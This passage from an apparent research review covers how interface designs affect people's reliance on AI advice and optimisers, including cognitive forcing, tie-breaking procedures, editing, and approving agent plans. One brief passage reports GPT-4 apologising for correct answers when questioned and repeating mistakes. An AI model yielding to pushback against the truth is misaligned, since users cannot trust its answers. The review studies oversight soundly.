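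This is weak evidence for medium-length answers. The researchers sorted the answers into three lengths afterwards instead of writing each answer at all three. Only seven answers were wrong, so each figure depends on two or three questions, which may have differed in difficulty. The plausible range for medium answers (36% to 71%) overlaps with those for short (13% to 42%) and long answers (17% to 49%).

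The researchers planted errors by changing the conclusion and leaving the reasoning intact, so each wrong answer contained an argument that didn't lead to its conclusion. The explanations therefore looked different when the answer was wrong, but people still missed about half of the errors or more. An explanation that could reveal an error won't necessarily help if people don't read it closely.

### Telling people about a system's limits

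A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" can lower trust overall, but it can't help anyone choose between two answers because it is the same beside both. Describing a specific limit is more useful if people can recognise when it applies. For example, a dispatcher who knows that the routing software ignores rush-hour traffic can check plans with many 8 a.m. visits more closely.

In a study of skin-lesion predictions, Ventura and colleagues gave participants one of five introductions: no examples, examples of confident predictions, examples of unconfident ones, one of each, or one of each plus a demonstration of a specific weakness. The demonstration showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could change the prediction a lot.

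The choice between confident and unconfident examples made no difference. Compared with the introduction that had no examples, the demonstration changed people's ratings of individual predictions. It had no clear effect on the questionnaire about the whole system once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. Participants didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than what they had been told. Their main comparison used the gap between each person's trust and the AI's performance on that person's cases. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in this gap, and the introduction about 3%. But the sets would explain much of the variation even if people noticed nothing about the AI's performance. If everyone rates their trust at 70, the gap is 10 points for people whose AI is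 right 80% of the time and 20 points for people whose AI is right 50% of the time. The introductions explained 5.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, nearly as much as the 6.4% that the sets explained.

### Explaining an optimiser

Route planners need a different kind of explanation, because users usually want to know whether a better plan exists. Research on explaining optimisers has mostly measured whether people find the explanations clear or useful. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), for example, 130 people compared explanations of a meeting schedule and tended to favour the shorter ones. This supports keeping explanations short, but the experiment did not test whether people could spot a bad schedule.

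Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, measured how explanations affected people's performance with Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good settings by building a model from those tried so far and using it to choose the next ones. The 213 participants adjusted a virtual egg cooker to produce a soft-boiled egg, starting from the optimiser's recommendation. Everyone worked both with only the recommendation and with an added explanation of which settings to leave unchanged and how far to adjust the others. Depending on the group, the explanation was a bar chart, a list of rules or a sentence. All three formats helped people succeed more often and in fewer attempts, and none was better than the others.

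These explanations worked as instructions. People also saw the result of each attempt, so they didn't need to decide in advance how much to trust the optimiser. Chakraborty and colleagues did not vary the optimiser's quality, and a poor optimiser would have produced instructions that were just as tidy but wrong.

Contrastive explanations, which answer questions of the form "Why this and not that?", are more promising for judging a plan. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) describes software that traces the constraints behind an optimiser's decision and uses a language model to put them into words. A dispatcher might ask why a customer is in van 2 and not van 3, and learn that adding the customer would make van 3 miss its ten o'clock appointment, which the dispatcher can check on the timeline. If the plan were poor, the true answer to some question like this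 would be that the change shortens the route.

The dispatcher would still have to ask about the right customer. A tight lower bound on the distance, if the solver can calculate one, covers every alternative at once. The developers of the contrastive method plan to test it with students who receive recommended degree plans, but they will measure only satisfaction, usefulness and completeness. To find out whether the method helps people judge plans, they would also need to include some poor plans.

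### Displays that have nothing to do with quality

Wall, Matzen and colleagues define "trust junk" in *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs* as a display that raises trust but has no meaningful connection with the underlying model or data. They reviewed 65 papers on visualisation and identified nine common claims about what builds trust, including explanations, interactivity and attractive design. The findings often conflict, and something that raises trust in one system can lower it in another. Wall and colleagues compare these design choices to knobs that a designer can turn up too far, by accident or to mislead.

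In some research, explanations that added no information raised trust as much as explanations that did. Simply having an explanation seems to have reassured people. The rescaled progress chart in the route-planning experiment may have reassured people in a similar way, since its line fell equally far for good and poor solvers.

An experimenter can test whether a display's content helps people judge answers by comparing it with a placebo, which looks the same but has content from another case. Suppose a routing program shows a confidence score beside each plan. One group sees the real scores, a second sees the same scores shuffled among the plans, and a third sees none. If real and shuffled scores raise trust equally, and people with real scores are no better than the other groups at picking out the poor plans, people are responding to the presence of a score rather than its value.

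*xInv* (2025) used a related comparison to test written descriptions of how an optimiser had reached its solution. Fifty people rated how well each description matched pictures of the run it described and pictures of a different run with shuffled obstacles. They rated the correct pictures as the better match, so the descriptions contained information about the run, although this doesn't show that readers could tell a good run from a bad one. Placebos work best for scores, charts and heatmaps, because a dispatcher would soon notice if an explanation described the wrong customers.

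## Choosing when people see the answer and how much thought they must give it

Good evidence beside an answer can't help someone who accepts the answer without reading the evidence. Some interaction modes therefore change when people see the solver's output, or what they must do before accepting it, without changing the output itself. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. The term comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors stop and think before they settle on a diagnosis.

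| Mode | What the user does | What it is meant to interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Gives an answer, then sees the solver's and may revise | Starting from the solver's answer and moving too little from it, known as anchoring |
| Wait | Looks at the problem for a fixed time before the answer appears | Accepting before forming any view |
| Request | Clicks a button to see the answer | Consulting the solver out of habit |
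| Justify | Writes a reason before accepting | Accepting without knowing why |
| Answer questions | Answers questions about the output, such as what it takes for granted | Skimming a long output because it looks competent |

None of these modes adds information about the answer. A dispatcher who waits 30 seconds for a route plan still doesn't know whether a shorter route exists. Extra thought can improve discrimination (d′) only if people know enough, or can find out enough, to recognise a poor answer. Otherwise it may just raise their threshold for accepting answers (c), so that they reject more good answers as well as more bad ones.

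### The founding experiment

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of cases it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient. It also listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a careful person could notice that, say, the rice was missing.

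In the standard conditions, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Some of these displays also gave a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. In the forcing conditions, people saw the same suggestion and explanation only after asking for them, giving their own answer, or waiting 30 seconds. Another condition had no AI. Each person worked in two conditions, with 12 scored meals in each. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

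| | No AI | Standard displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, and the three forcing designs did not clearly differ. But when the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI, and overall accuracy hardly changed. These figures imply that people followed about 72% of the AI's right suggestions with the standard displays and 67% with forcing. With forcing, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, and c from about −0.5 to −0.2. So people accepted fewer suggestions with forcing, and they also seem to have become somewhat better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The calculation is rough because the published averages are statistically adjusted.

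Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off between effectiveness and popularity. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but no more difficult, and the small drops in trust and preference could be due to chance. People did best on the AI's errors in the conditions they trusted and liked least, and this correlation is stronger evidence of the trade-off. They may have given those conditions low ratings because the extra effort annoyed them or because they noticed the AI's errors.

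The benefit may also depend on how much a person enjoys demanding thinking, a trait psychologists call Need for Cognition. The researchers split participants into two halves by their scores on a four-item questionnaire. In the higher-scoring half, forcing reduced the share who followed wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. In the lower-scoring half, the share fell from 50% to 37%, but that drop could be due to chance.

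However, both halves became better at identifying the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% in the high half and from 9% to 26% in the low half). The evidence of unequal benefit is clearer in the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, where success rose from 2% to 11% in the high half and from 3% to 6% in the low half. The people who benefited most also liked the forcing designs less than the standard displays.

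### Radiologists who judged first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the answer-first mode on professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's assessment along with each X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's assessment, and could then revise them.

After seeing the AI's assessment, the eight radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, which was about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. They reported 65% of the findings that the AI flagged, while radiologists who saw its assessment from the start reported 71%.

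The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, which let the researchers estimate the influence of the flag itself. Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment immediately reported 20% of findings just below that threshold and 48% of findings just above it. Those who answered before seeing it reported 25% and 40%. The flags had little extra influence on findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because radiologists looked harder for those.

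Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not clearly improve anyone's judgement. The table covers the findings that radiologists usually agree on, where the ground truth is most reliable.

| | Correct when AI right | Correct when AI wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shown at once | 96% | 62% | 2.1 | −0.7 |
| Answer first | 94% | 66% | 2.0 | −0.6 |

The last two columns are calculated here from the published rates. They suggest that answering first made radiologists slightly less inclined to agree with the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. Across all findings, radiologists were 91% accurate when they saw the AI's answer at once and 90% accurate when they answered first, while the AI alone was 94% accurate. With 19 participants, the study could have missed a small benefit.

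Forcing may have helped more in the meal task because the wrong suggestions came with a visible clue, the missing ingredient. A radiologist checking a wrong flag on an X-ray has to look at the same image again.

### Tests with language models

People may skim a language model's long outputs, so some designers ask them questions about what the model wrote. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which questions that made people reason about a model's answer helped them recognise flawed claims. A larger test of such questions had a less certain result. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plans for five writing tasks, along with drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step.

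One group took a short quiz on the assumptions behind steps in the plan. A second group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. The quiz group had the lowest rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance, as we would expect if the quiz helped people tell good plans from poor ones. But it did clearly better than only the second group. In direct comparisons, no exercise was clearly better than doing none.

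In a further analysis, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the quiz more than halved the odds of an accurate judgement. Accuracy in this analysis was also higher on plans with errors, although it was lower on them in the simple averages. If the researchers coded accuracy backwards, that would explain both reversals, and the adjusted result would favour the quiz. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence either way. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, but it did no better than the quiz alone, which suggests that people's opinions are a poor guide to which exercise works.

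*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making people think before a chatbot writes for them matters more than making them wait. The 398 participants wrote an essay about the four-day working week. One group had a chatbot that would discuss the topic from the start but would write text only once their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. In a comparison group, each person's chatbot became able to write text at the same point as it had for someone in the first group, whatever the person had done by then. The remaining participants had an ordinary chatbot or none.

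Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same topic, half of them flawed, without AI help. People who had to state an argument first were faster at judging the passages than the other chatbot users, but they had spent longer on the essay, so their whole session took about as long as everyone else's. They detected errors about as accurately as the group with the matched delay and were better at naming the type of error. Across all groups, people recognised only 49% of the flawed passages.

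The comparison between thinking and waiting is weaker than intended. The researchers recruited the matched-delay group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and a software fault stopped the chatbot from unlocking on schedule for 14 of the group's 94 members. Even so, the group's results show that making people wait does not ensure that they state a position and an argument first. Of the 60 people whose chatbot unlocked before they finished, 38 had not yet done so, and 16 of those 38 had written nothing.

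Other results are mixed. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicting income or reoffending with an AI's help also saw a language model's analyses, either one at a time or all at once. Neither version clearly changed their accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people in a hurry wrote better essays with access to a language model from the start, while people with enough time tended to do better if they worked alone first. That experiment measured essay quality, so it doesn't show whether either group was better at judging the model's output.

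### Collecting human and AI answers separately

Answering first protects people's judgement from the AI's influence, but they must then decide whether to abandon their own answer. Berger and colleagues studied a procedure, called a hybrid confirmation tree, that gives this decision to someone else. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person answers the question to break the tie.

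The researchers compared it with ordinary AI advice by reanalysing ten data sets, which contained 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, classifying colonoscopy videos, judging reviews and headlines, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. For each case, they simulated the tie-breaking by taking people who had answered without AI, trying every pairing of a first person with a tie-breaker, and averaging the results.

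The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. Chance could explain the smallest differences. The table shows what happened when the AI contradicted the first person.

| | AI right (21% of all cases) | AI wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person with advice switched to the AI's answer | 34% | 20% |
| Tie-breaker chose the AI's answer | 71% | 53% |

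Berger and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results of advice: people can't tell right advice from wrong well enough, and they take too little of it. These averages point mostly to the second reason. People with advice and tie-breakers were almost equally good at telling right from wrong (d′ of 0.43 and 0.48), but tie-breakers backed the AI far more often (c of −0.31, compared with 0.63 for people with advice), and the AI was right in most disagreements.

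By the same averages, tie-breakers got about 21 of the 34 disagreements in every 100 cases right, compared with about 17 or 18 for people with advice. Always following the AI would also have got 21 right. So the tree can beat advice without beating the AI alone, although it did beat the AI alone in some data sets. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those differences held elsewhere, the tree would be less accurate than advice with an AI that was right less than about 53% of the time.

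#### When each approach should win

The researchers also built a model to predict which approach would win. Suppose people working alone are right with probability h and the AI is right with probability θ. When the AI contradicts them, people take right advice at rate H and wrong advice at rate F. Then

accuracy with a tie-breaker = hθ + h(1 − θ)h + (1 − h)θh

accuracy with advice = hθ + h(1 − θ)(1 − F) + (1 − h)θH

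In each formula, the first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right, the second covers those where only the person was right at first, and the third covers those where only the AI was. The formulas differ only in how they handle disagreements. A tie-breaker sides with a right AI at rate h and with a wrong one at rate 1 − h, so the tree is equivalent to an advice-taker with c = 0 and d′ = 2z(h). That d′ is 1.05 for people who are right 70% of the time, 2.56 for those right 90% of the time, and 0.05 for those right 51% of the time.

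The examples below apply the formulas to two kinds of advice-taker. A reluctant one takes 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, as in the data. A willing one takes 90% of right advice and 85% of wrong advice.

| Person alone | AI alone | Reluctant advice-taker | Willing advice-taker | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 75% | 80% | 83% |
| 80% | 70% | 80% | 72% | 86% |
| 51% | 87% | 64% | 84% | 69% |

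The tree does better than advice when people are reasonably good at the task alone. Advice does better when the AI is much better than people and they mostly follow it, or when they are unusually good at recognising its errors. The last row resembles the hotel-review data, where people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The tree still did better than ordinary advice there, because people followed too little of the advice. But it did worse than advice in three of the versions that added an explanation or a statement of the AI's accuracy. Across 16 such comparisons from four data sets, the tree was clearly better in 11.

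The model predicted the winner in 37 of 41 comparisons, even though it assumes that people and AI make independent errors. In the data, tie-breakers backed a wrong AI 53% of the time, probably because some cases are hard for everyone.

The tree needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. It did worse than advice when the tie-breakers came from the least accurate third of participants, so a firm should give that role to its best people. Live tie-breakers might also behave differently, because they would know from being asked that there was a disagreement. The method suits tasks where two answers can match, such as diagnoses and fact-checks, but a dispatcher's route plan would almost never be identical to the software's. It also doesn't teach anyone how good the solver is, because a fixed rule replaces the decision about whether to trust it.

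### A short lesson before use

Training asks people to make the extra effort before they start work, rather than on every answer. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. They then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, checking the answer and revising the prompt.

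Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended, all in the grades for ages 13 to 15, used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The researchers had left important details out of half the prompts without telling the pupils, and these prompts usually led to poor answers.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a good prompt as suggested | 74% | 79% |
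| Used a poor prompt as suggested | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59% | 28% |

The workshop pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers also depended more on whether the prompt had been good. This is better evidence that they could tell good from poor than the figures for using prompts, because the workshop did not clearly affect their use of poor prompts more than their use of good ones. Their final scores were modestly higher.

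Which classes attended the workshop depended on the school's timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand. The researchers also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. A test two days later can't show whether the habit lasts. The result is still more encouraging than that of the brief introductions to the skin-lesion AI, which did not improve calibration. One possible reason is that the pupils practised checking answers instead of only hearing about errors.

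### Time, annoyance and clicking through

The meal experiment gives a rough idea of what people gain and lose from forcing. In 100 decisions with an AI that was wrong on 25, forcing added about five correct answers where the AI was wrong and lost about four where it was right. A 30-second wait before each answer would take 50 minutes, for a net gain of about one correct decision. With an AI that was wrong on only 10, the same rates would produce a net loss of two or three. Forcing makes more sense when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

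The added time is not always this long. The radiologists who answered first took no longer than the others, at about 190 seconds per image. But they felt slower, rating the AI's contribution to their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 among those who saw its assessment at once. Annoyance could therefore lead people to abandon a mode that adds little time.

People may also learn to satisfy the requirement without thinking. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people use six chatbots with deliberate obstacles, such as hiding the response unless the user held down four keys. All six increased workload and the time people took, and people spent some of their effort on the obstacle instead of the task. One chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words. During development, the researchers found this easy to get around,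 so they added a check for repetition.

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, which is too short to show whether people start clicking through the extra step without much thought. Interest may have faded among the radiologists. Those who answered first called the AI useful less often than the others did, and the gap grew from under 10 percentage points over the first five images to as much as 30 over the last five. An experimenter could test for clicking through by running a study for several weeks, planting equally difficult errors early and late, and logging the time people spend on the extra step. If that time falls while over-reliance rises, people have probably stopped giving the step much thought.

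Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision, which would also give people less practice at clicking through. The AI's uncertainty could trigger the extra step, as long as its confidence is lower when it is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes another possible signal, the user's current level of trust, on the hypothesis that people rely on the AI too much when trust is high and too little when it is low. An extra step before accepting the AI's answer would suit people who over-rely on it but could make under-reliance worse.

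## Letting people test, edit and steer the solver

Acting on an output reveals its quality when people can make a change that matters, see its effect before they have to decide, and reliably compare the new version with the old one. For example, a dispatcher who moves a customer to another van learns something new about the route plan because the driving time rises or falls, whereas a forced 30-second wait adds no information about the plan.

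The comparison is the condition most often missing. Suppose a user tries one change, which would improve a poor output 40% of the time and a good output never. If the screen shows an exact measure of quality, a successful change proves that the output could have been better, and a failed one multiplies the odds that it is good by 1.67. If the user instead judges by eye and picks the better version only 70% of the time, they will seem to improve a poor output 46% of the time (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) and a good one 30% of the time. An apparent success then multiplies the odds that the output is poor by only 1.5, and an apparent failure multiplies the odds that it is good by 1.3; if the user could only guess which version is better, neither result would change the odds.

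| Output | A change that matters | What the user sees | Reliable comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff schedule | Swap two people's shifts | New cost and any unfilled shifts | Yes, for whatever the software counts |
| Program with tests | Rewrite a line | Tests pass or fail within seconds | Yes, for the cases tested |
| Essay | Rewrite a paragraph | The new wording | Only the user's own judgement |
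| Medical forecast | Raise a patient's risk from 20% to 30% | A different number | Not until the illness appears or doesn't |

*Supporting non-expert users in modelling and understanding AI* (Kropf, 2024) describes an interface in which managers set rules and priorities for staff schedules, generate several schedules and compare them. This can show a manager how a priority, such as giving everyone their preferred hours, makes the schedule worse in other ways. But every schedule comes from the same solver, so comparing them won't reveal a better arrangement that the solver always misses.

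Someone can polish a paragraph of an essay and still miss a false claim in it. With a medical forecast, changing the inputs is more informative than changing the answer. If a patient's predicted risk of a stroke falls when a doctor enters a higher blood pressure, the doctor has reason to be suspicious. This test requires medical knowledge, and an inaccurate model can still pass it. *You should not control what you do not understand* (2020) argues that control over an AI model may be dangerous for users who don't understand how it works.

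### When control raises trust in any solver

The main objection to using editing to calibrate trust is that people may trust a solver more simply because they are allowed to change it. Dietvorst and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they looked for a remedy for algorithm aversion. Participants used nine facts about each high-school student to forecast the student's percentile rank on a maths test. They learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose whether to use the model or only their own forecasts to earn a bonus.

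| What people could do to the model's forecasts | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| *Study 1 (288 people, including a group that made no such choice)* | |
| Nothing | 32% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| *Study 2 (816 people)* | |
| Nothing | 47% |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

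Adjusting a forecast by two percentiles makes little difference when the typical error is 17.5 percentiles. People also made their choice before adjusting anything, so they couldn't have learned about the model by testing it. Permission to adjust it was enough to make more of them choose it. In a further study, permission raised the share who chose the model from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose an earlier participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%. People seem to like having some control over any imperfect source.

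Letting people adjust a model can also make them more willing to use it later without adjustments. In a third study, with 818 people, some participants could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round and others had to use them unchanged. Before the second round, 30% of the first group chose to use the model without adjustments, compared with 12% of the second. Part of this difference may instead arise because people who couldn't adjust the model made no forecasts of their own, so they never saw how badly they would have done.

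This is useful for a firm with a good model. In the second round of that study, people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 17.9 for people who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles and 18.2 for those who left them unchanged. But Dietvorst and his co-authors did not compare a good model with a bad one, so their results don't show whether control would have raised the use of a bad model just as much. If it would have, control doesn't help people tell good models from bad ones.

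*Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better* (Roy, Zhang and Vogel, 2019) did vary accuracy, in an experiment where 750 people played a game using either automation or manual control. When people could easily correct the result, their satisfaction stayed the same even if the automation was very inaccurate. Satisfaction ratings would therefore be a poor guide to the quality of a solver that people can edit. However, satisfaction is not the same as trust, and people have less reason to mind errors they can easily fix. Participants also strongly preferred manual control, although it was much slower, and even when the controls were very poor, so wanting control is different from wanting to rely on the automation.

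The route-planning experiment is the best evidence that editing can do more than please people, since editing with the re-optimise button lowered trust in the medium solver. This may have happened because people saw the new distance after every change. To test this, an experimenter could let two groups edit plans from a good and a poor solver, and show the distance to only one group. If control alone raises trust, both groups will trust both solvers more than people who can't edit do. If seeing the distance helps, only the group that sees it will become better at telling the solvers apart.

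### Experts who wanted to adjust the plan

Professionals have more at stake when they accept a solver's plan, and more knowledge to judge it with. In *Understanding the Relationship between Interactive Optimisation and Visual Analytics*, Liu, Dwyer and colleagues studied eight radiation oncology professionals who plan brachytherapy for prostate cancer. One of the eight was a co-author, who served as the pilot participant. In brachytherapy, a surgeon implants small radioactive "seeds" in the prostate. Treatment usually covers the whole gland, but the study concerned focal therapy, a newer approach that gives the tumours a higher dose than the rest of the prostate.

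Participants made a focal plan by hand, judged two plans from an optimiser, and used an interactive tool to improve one of them. They could add or remove seeds and steer the needles. Before and after these tasks, they ranked manual planning, full automation and interactive optimisation by preference and by trust. One participant felt unqualified to make or edit a plan and only judged the automatic ones.

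Six of the eight participants preferred interactive optimisation both before and after the experiment. At the end, four trusted it most and the other four trusted manual planning most. All eight trusted full automation least, and one said, "Optimisation is like a black-box and I don't trust any black-box." Yet they ranked one of the two automatic plans about as highly as the manual and edited ones.

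Using the tool did not clearly raise trust in interactive optimisation. Four people trusted interactive optimisation most throughout. Three others wanted to try the methods before ranking their trust in them, and all three ended up trusting manual planning most. The researchers found a clearer change in opinions of the treatment. Three of the five people who had first preferred whole-gland therapy changed their minds.

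The study can't show whether that change was justified. Focal therapy was new to the participants, who were unsure what an acceptable plan looked like, so there was no agreed standard of quality, and nobody used the plans on patients. There was also no comparison group that learned about focal therapy without editing plans, so participants might have warmed to it because of the tool's pictures of tumour density, which several praised, or because it had become familiar.

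### Steering through conversation

Users can steer a chatbot without editing its output, by answering its questions or objecting to its replies. The answer may then suit them better, but the conversation rarely gives them an independent way to check whether the answer is right.

The November 2026 experiment *Is That Clear?* tested what happens when an assistant asks clarifying questions before it answers. The 180 participants made everyday choices such as finding an apartment or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person then saw three responses, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, someone who needed a smart lock within a week and wanted to install it themselves might see one that they could install but that took two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could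 find the error by comparing each response with them.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all responses | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct responses | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, responses with an error | 39% | 52% |
| d′ (sensitivity) | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| c (threshold for accepting) | 0.00 | −0.38 |

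The last two rows are calculated here from the published rates. Being asked questions made people more willing to accept a response but hardly changed how well they told good responses from bad ones. Trust ratings did not differ clearly between the groups, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. Without questions, the assistant had to guess people's preferences, and people asked for something more to their taste after 19% of responses, compared with 11% after questions. Fewer such requests would raise acceptance of both correct and faulty responses, even if people checked just as carefully. People named the error in 30% of faulty responses after questions and 38% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

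The location of the errors is stronger evidence that the questions affected checking. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a response with an error in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. They named 23% of the errors in parts the assistant had asked about and 37% of the errors elsewhere. A person who has just chosen to install the lock may see that choice in the reply and overlook the delivery date. The researchers can't tell whether the exchange itself caused the difference or whether people looked less closely at text that matched their wishes.

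The experiment covered only errors that people could find on the page. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement but only one found a factual error that contradicted the linked sources. Answering questions about preferences is unlikely to help anyone find factual errors.

#### Mathematicians and language models

Arguing with a model after it has answered looks more like a test. *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) asked volunteers, from undergraduates to professors, to prove university-level theorems with help from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. There were at most 25 volunteers, and they could exchange up to 20 messages with a model on each problem. They then rated every reply for correctness and helpfulness without knowing which model had written it.

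Across 261 interactions, ratings of correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.83. The same person gave both ratings, so the correlation doesn't show that people found right answers more helpful than wrong ones. Some participants who had little confidence that they could solve a problem rated wrong answers as completely correct. The two ratings could also reasonably differ. One participant called a reply full of errors "somewhat useful" because it outlined a correct proof and included a theorem the proof needed.

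Objecting to an answer was often a poor way to test it. Sometimes a model kept apologising for a mistake and repeating it until the person gave up. In a separate case study, GPT-4 began to apologise when questioned about a correct answer. An apology is evidence of an error only if the model apologises more often when it is wrong. A better test is to change the problem in a way whose effect the user already knows. Wenda Li, one of the experts in the case studies, asked GPT-4 whether a proof about positive numbers still worked for particular values, including a negative one, and GPT-4 correctly answered that it didn't.

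The study's account of what models can do is out of date. The experts found that GPT-4 often failed at school algebra, but in 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. It has probably become harder to rate an answer that one can't check, because fewer people can find a mistake in advanced work.

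### Editing an agent's plan and approving its steps

An AI agent can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, for example by booking a flight or paying a bill. Its user may be able to edit its plan beforehand or approve each step. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than current ones. Participants worked through six simulated tasks, three with sound plans from the agent and three with flawed ones. They could edit the plan, supervise the steps, do both or do neither.

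The table covers the 63 people who could do neither. After reading each plan, they said whether they trusted that carrying it out would give a correct result.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Agent got the task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit-card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm setting | Sound | 94% | 95% |
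| Flight booking | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

People's trust in the plan was almost unrelated to how the task turned out. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. The trip plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so no one could have foreseen the failure from the plan. People became more doubtful after seeing the agent work, but 52% still trusted the finished currency exchange, which was always wrong.

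He and his co-authors report that people's trust in plans was calibrated about half the time, whichever mode they used. Trust counted as calibrated if someone trusted a perfect plan or distrusted any other, so a person who trusted all six original plans would also score 50%. People who could not edit trusted 87% of the sound plans and 87% of the flawed ones. But this measure can be harsh, because the flawed credit-card plan still worked most of the time and trusting it was often right.

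Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 to about 3.65 out of 5. Edits repaired the currency plan for some people, which raised success on that task from 0% to between 10% and 13%. But edits also damaged sound plans, and success at setting the alarm was 75% to 82% with editing, compared with 89% to 95% without it. People could not tell from the screen whether an edit had improved a plan until the agent had carried it out.

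#### Approving a step without checking it

The 124 people who supervised the steps could approve each action, send feedback or choose a different action themselves. Supervision clearly helped only with the trip to Japan, where the success rate rose from 3–6% to 22–23%. More than three-quarters of the supervised plans for that trip still failed, although someone had to approve every step. Some failures may have come from corrections that went wrong, but approval did not guarantee that anyone had compared the itinerary with the request.

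These participants had six short tasks and nothing of their own at stake. An agent used at work may ask for approval far more often, which gives people more chance to become complacent. An experimenter should therefore plant a few harmful steps among many harmless ones, report approval rates for each kind separately, and record whether people opened the details before approving.

Agents raise a further problem, because users need to see the effect of a payment before the agent makes it. If the system first runs the action on a copy and shows what would change, the user can learn from the result without being harmed by it. For example, a preview of the currency exchange could show one transaction when the user had asked for two.

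### Outputs that carry their own check

If an output comes with evidence that people or a computer can check, people don't have to test the output themselves. They then have less to judge, but the remaining judgements matter more.

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Suppose 70% of a model's programs are right, and the tests pass all of these and catch 80% of the wrong ones. A program that passes then has a 92% chance of being right. If the same model also wrote the tests and misread the request in the same way, the tests might catch only 20% of the wrong programs, and a program that passes would have a 74% chance of being right. Users who can't read the code can still read the tests and check whether they cover the important cases and expect the right results.

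#### Proving that no much better plan exists

For a route plan, the most useful check is an optimality gap. It compares the plan with a lower bound, which is a driving time that no plan can beat:

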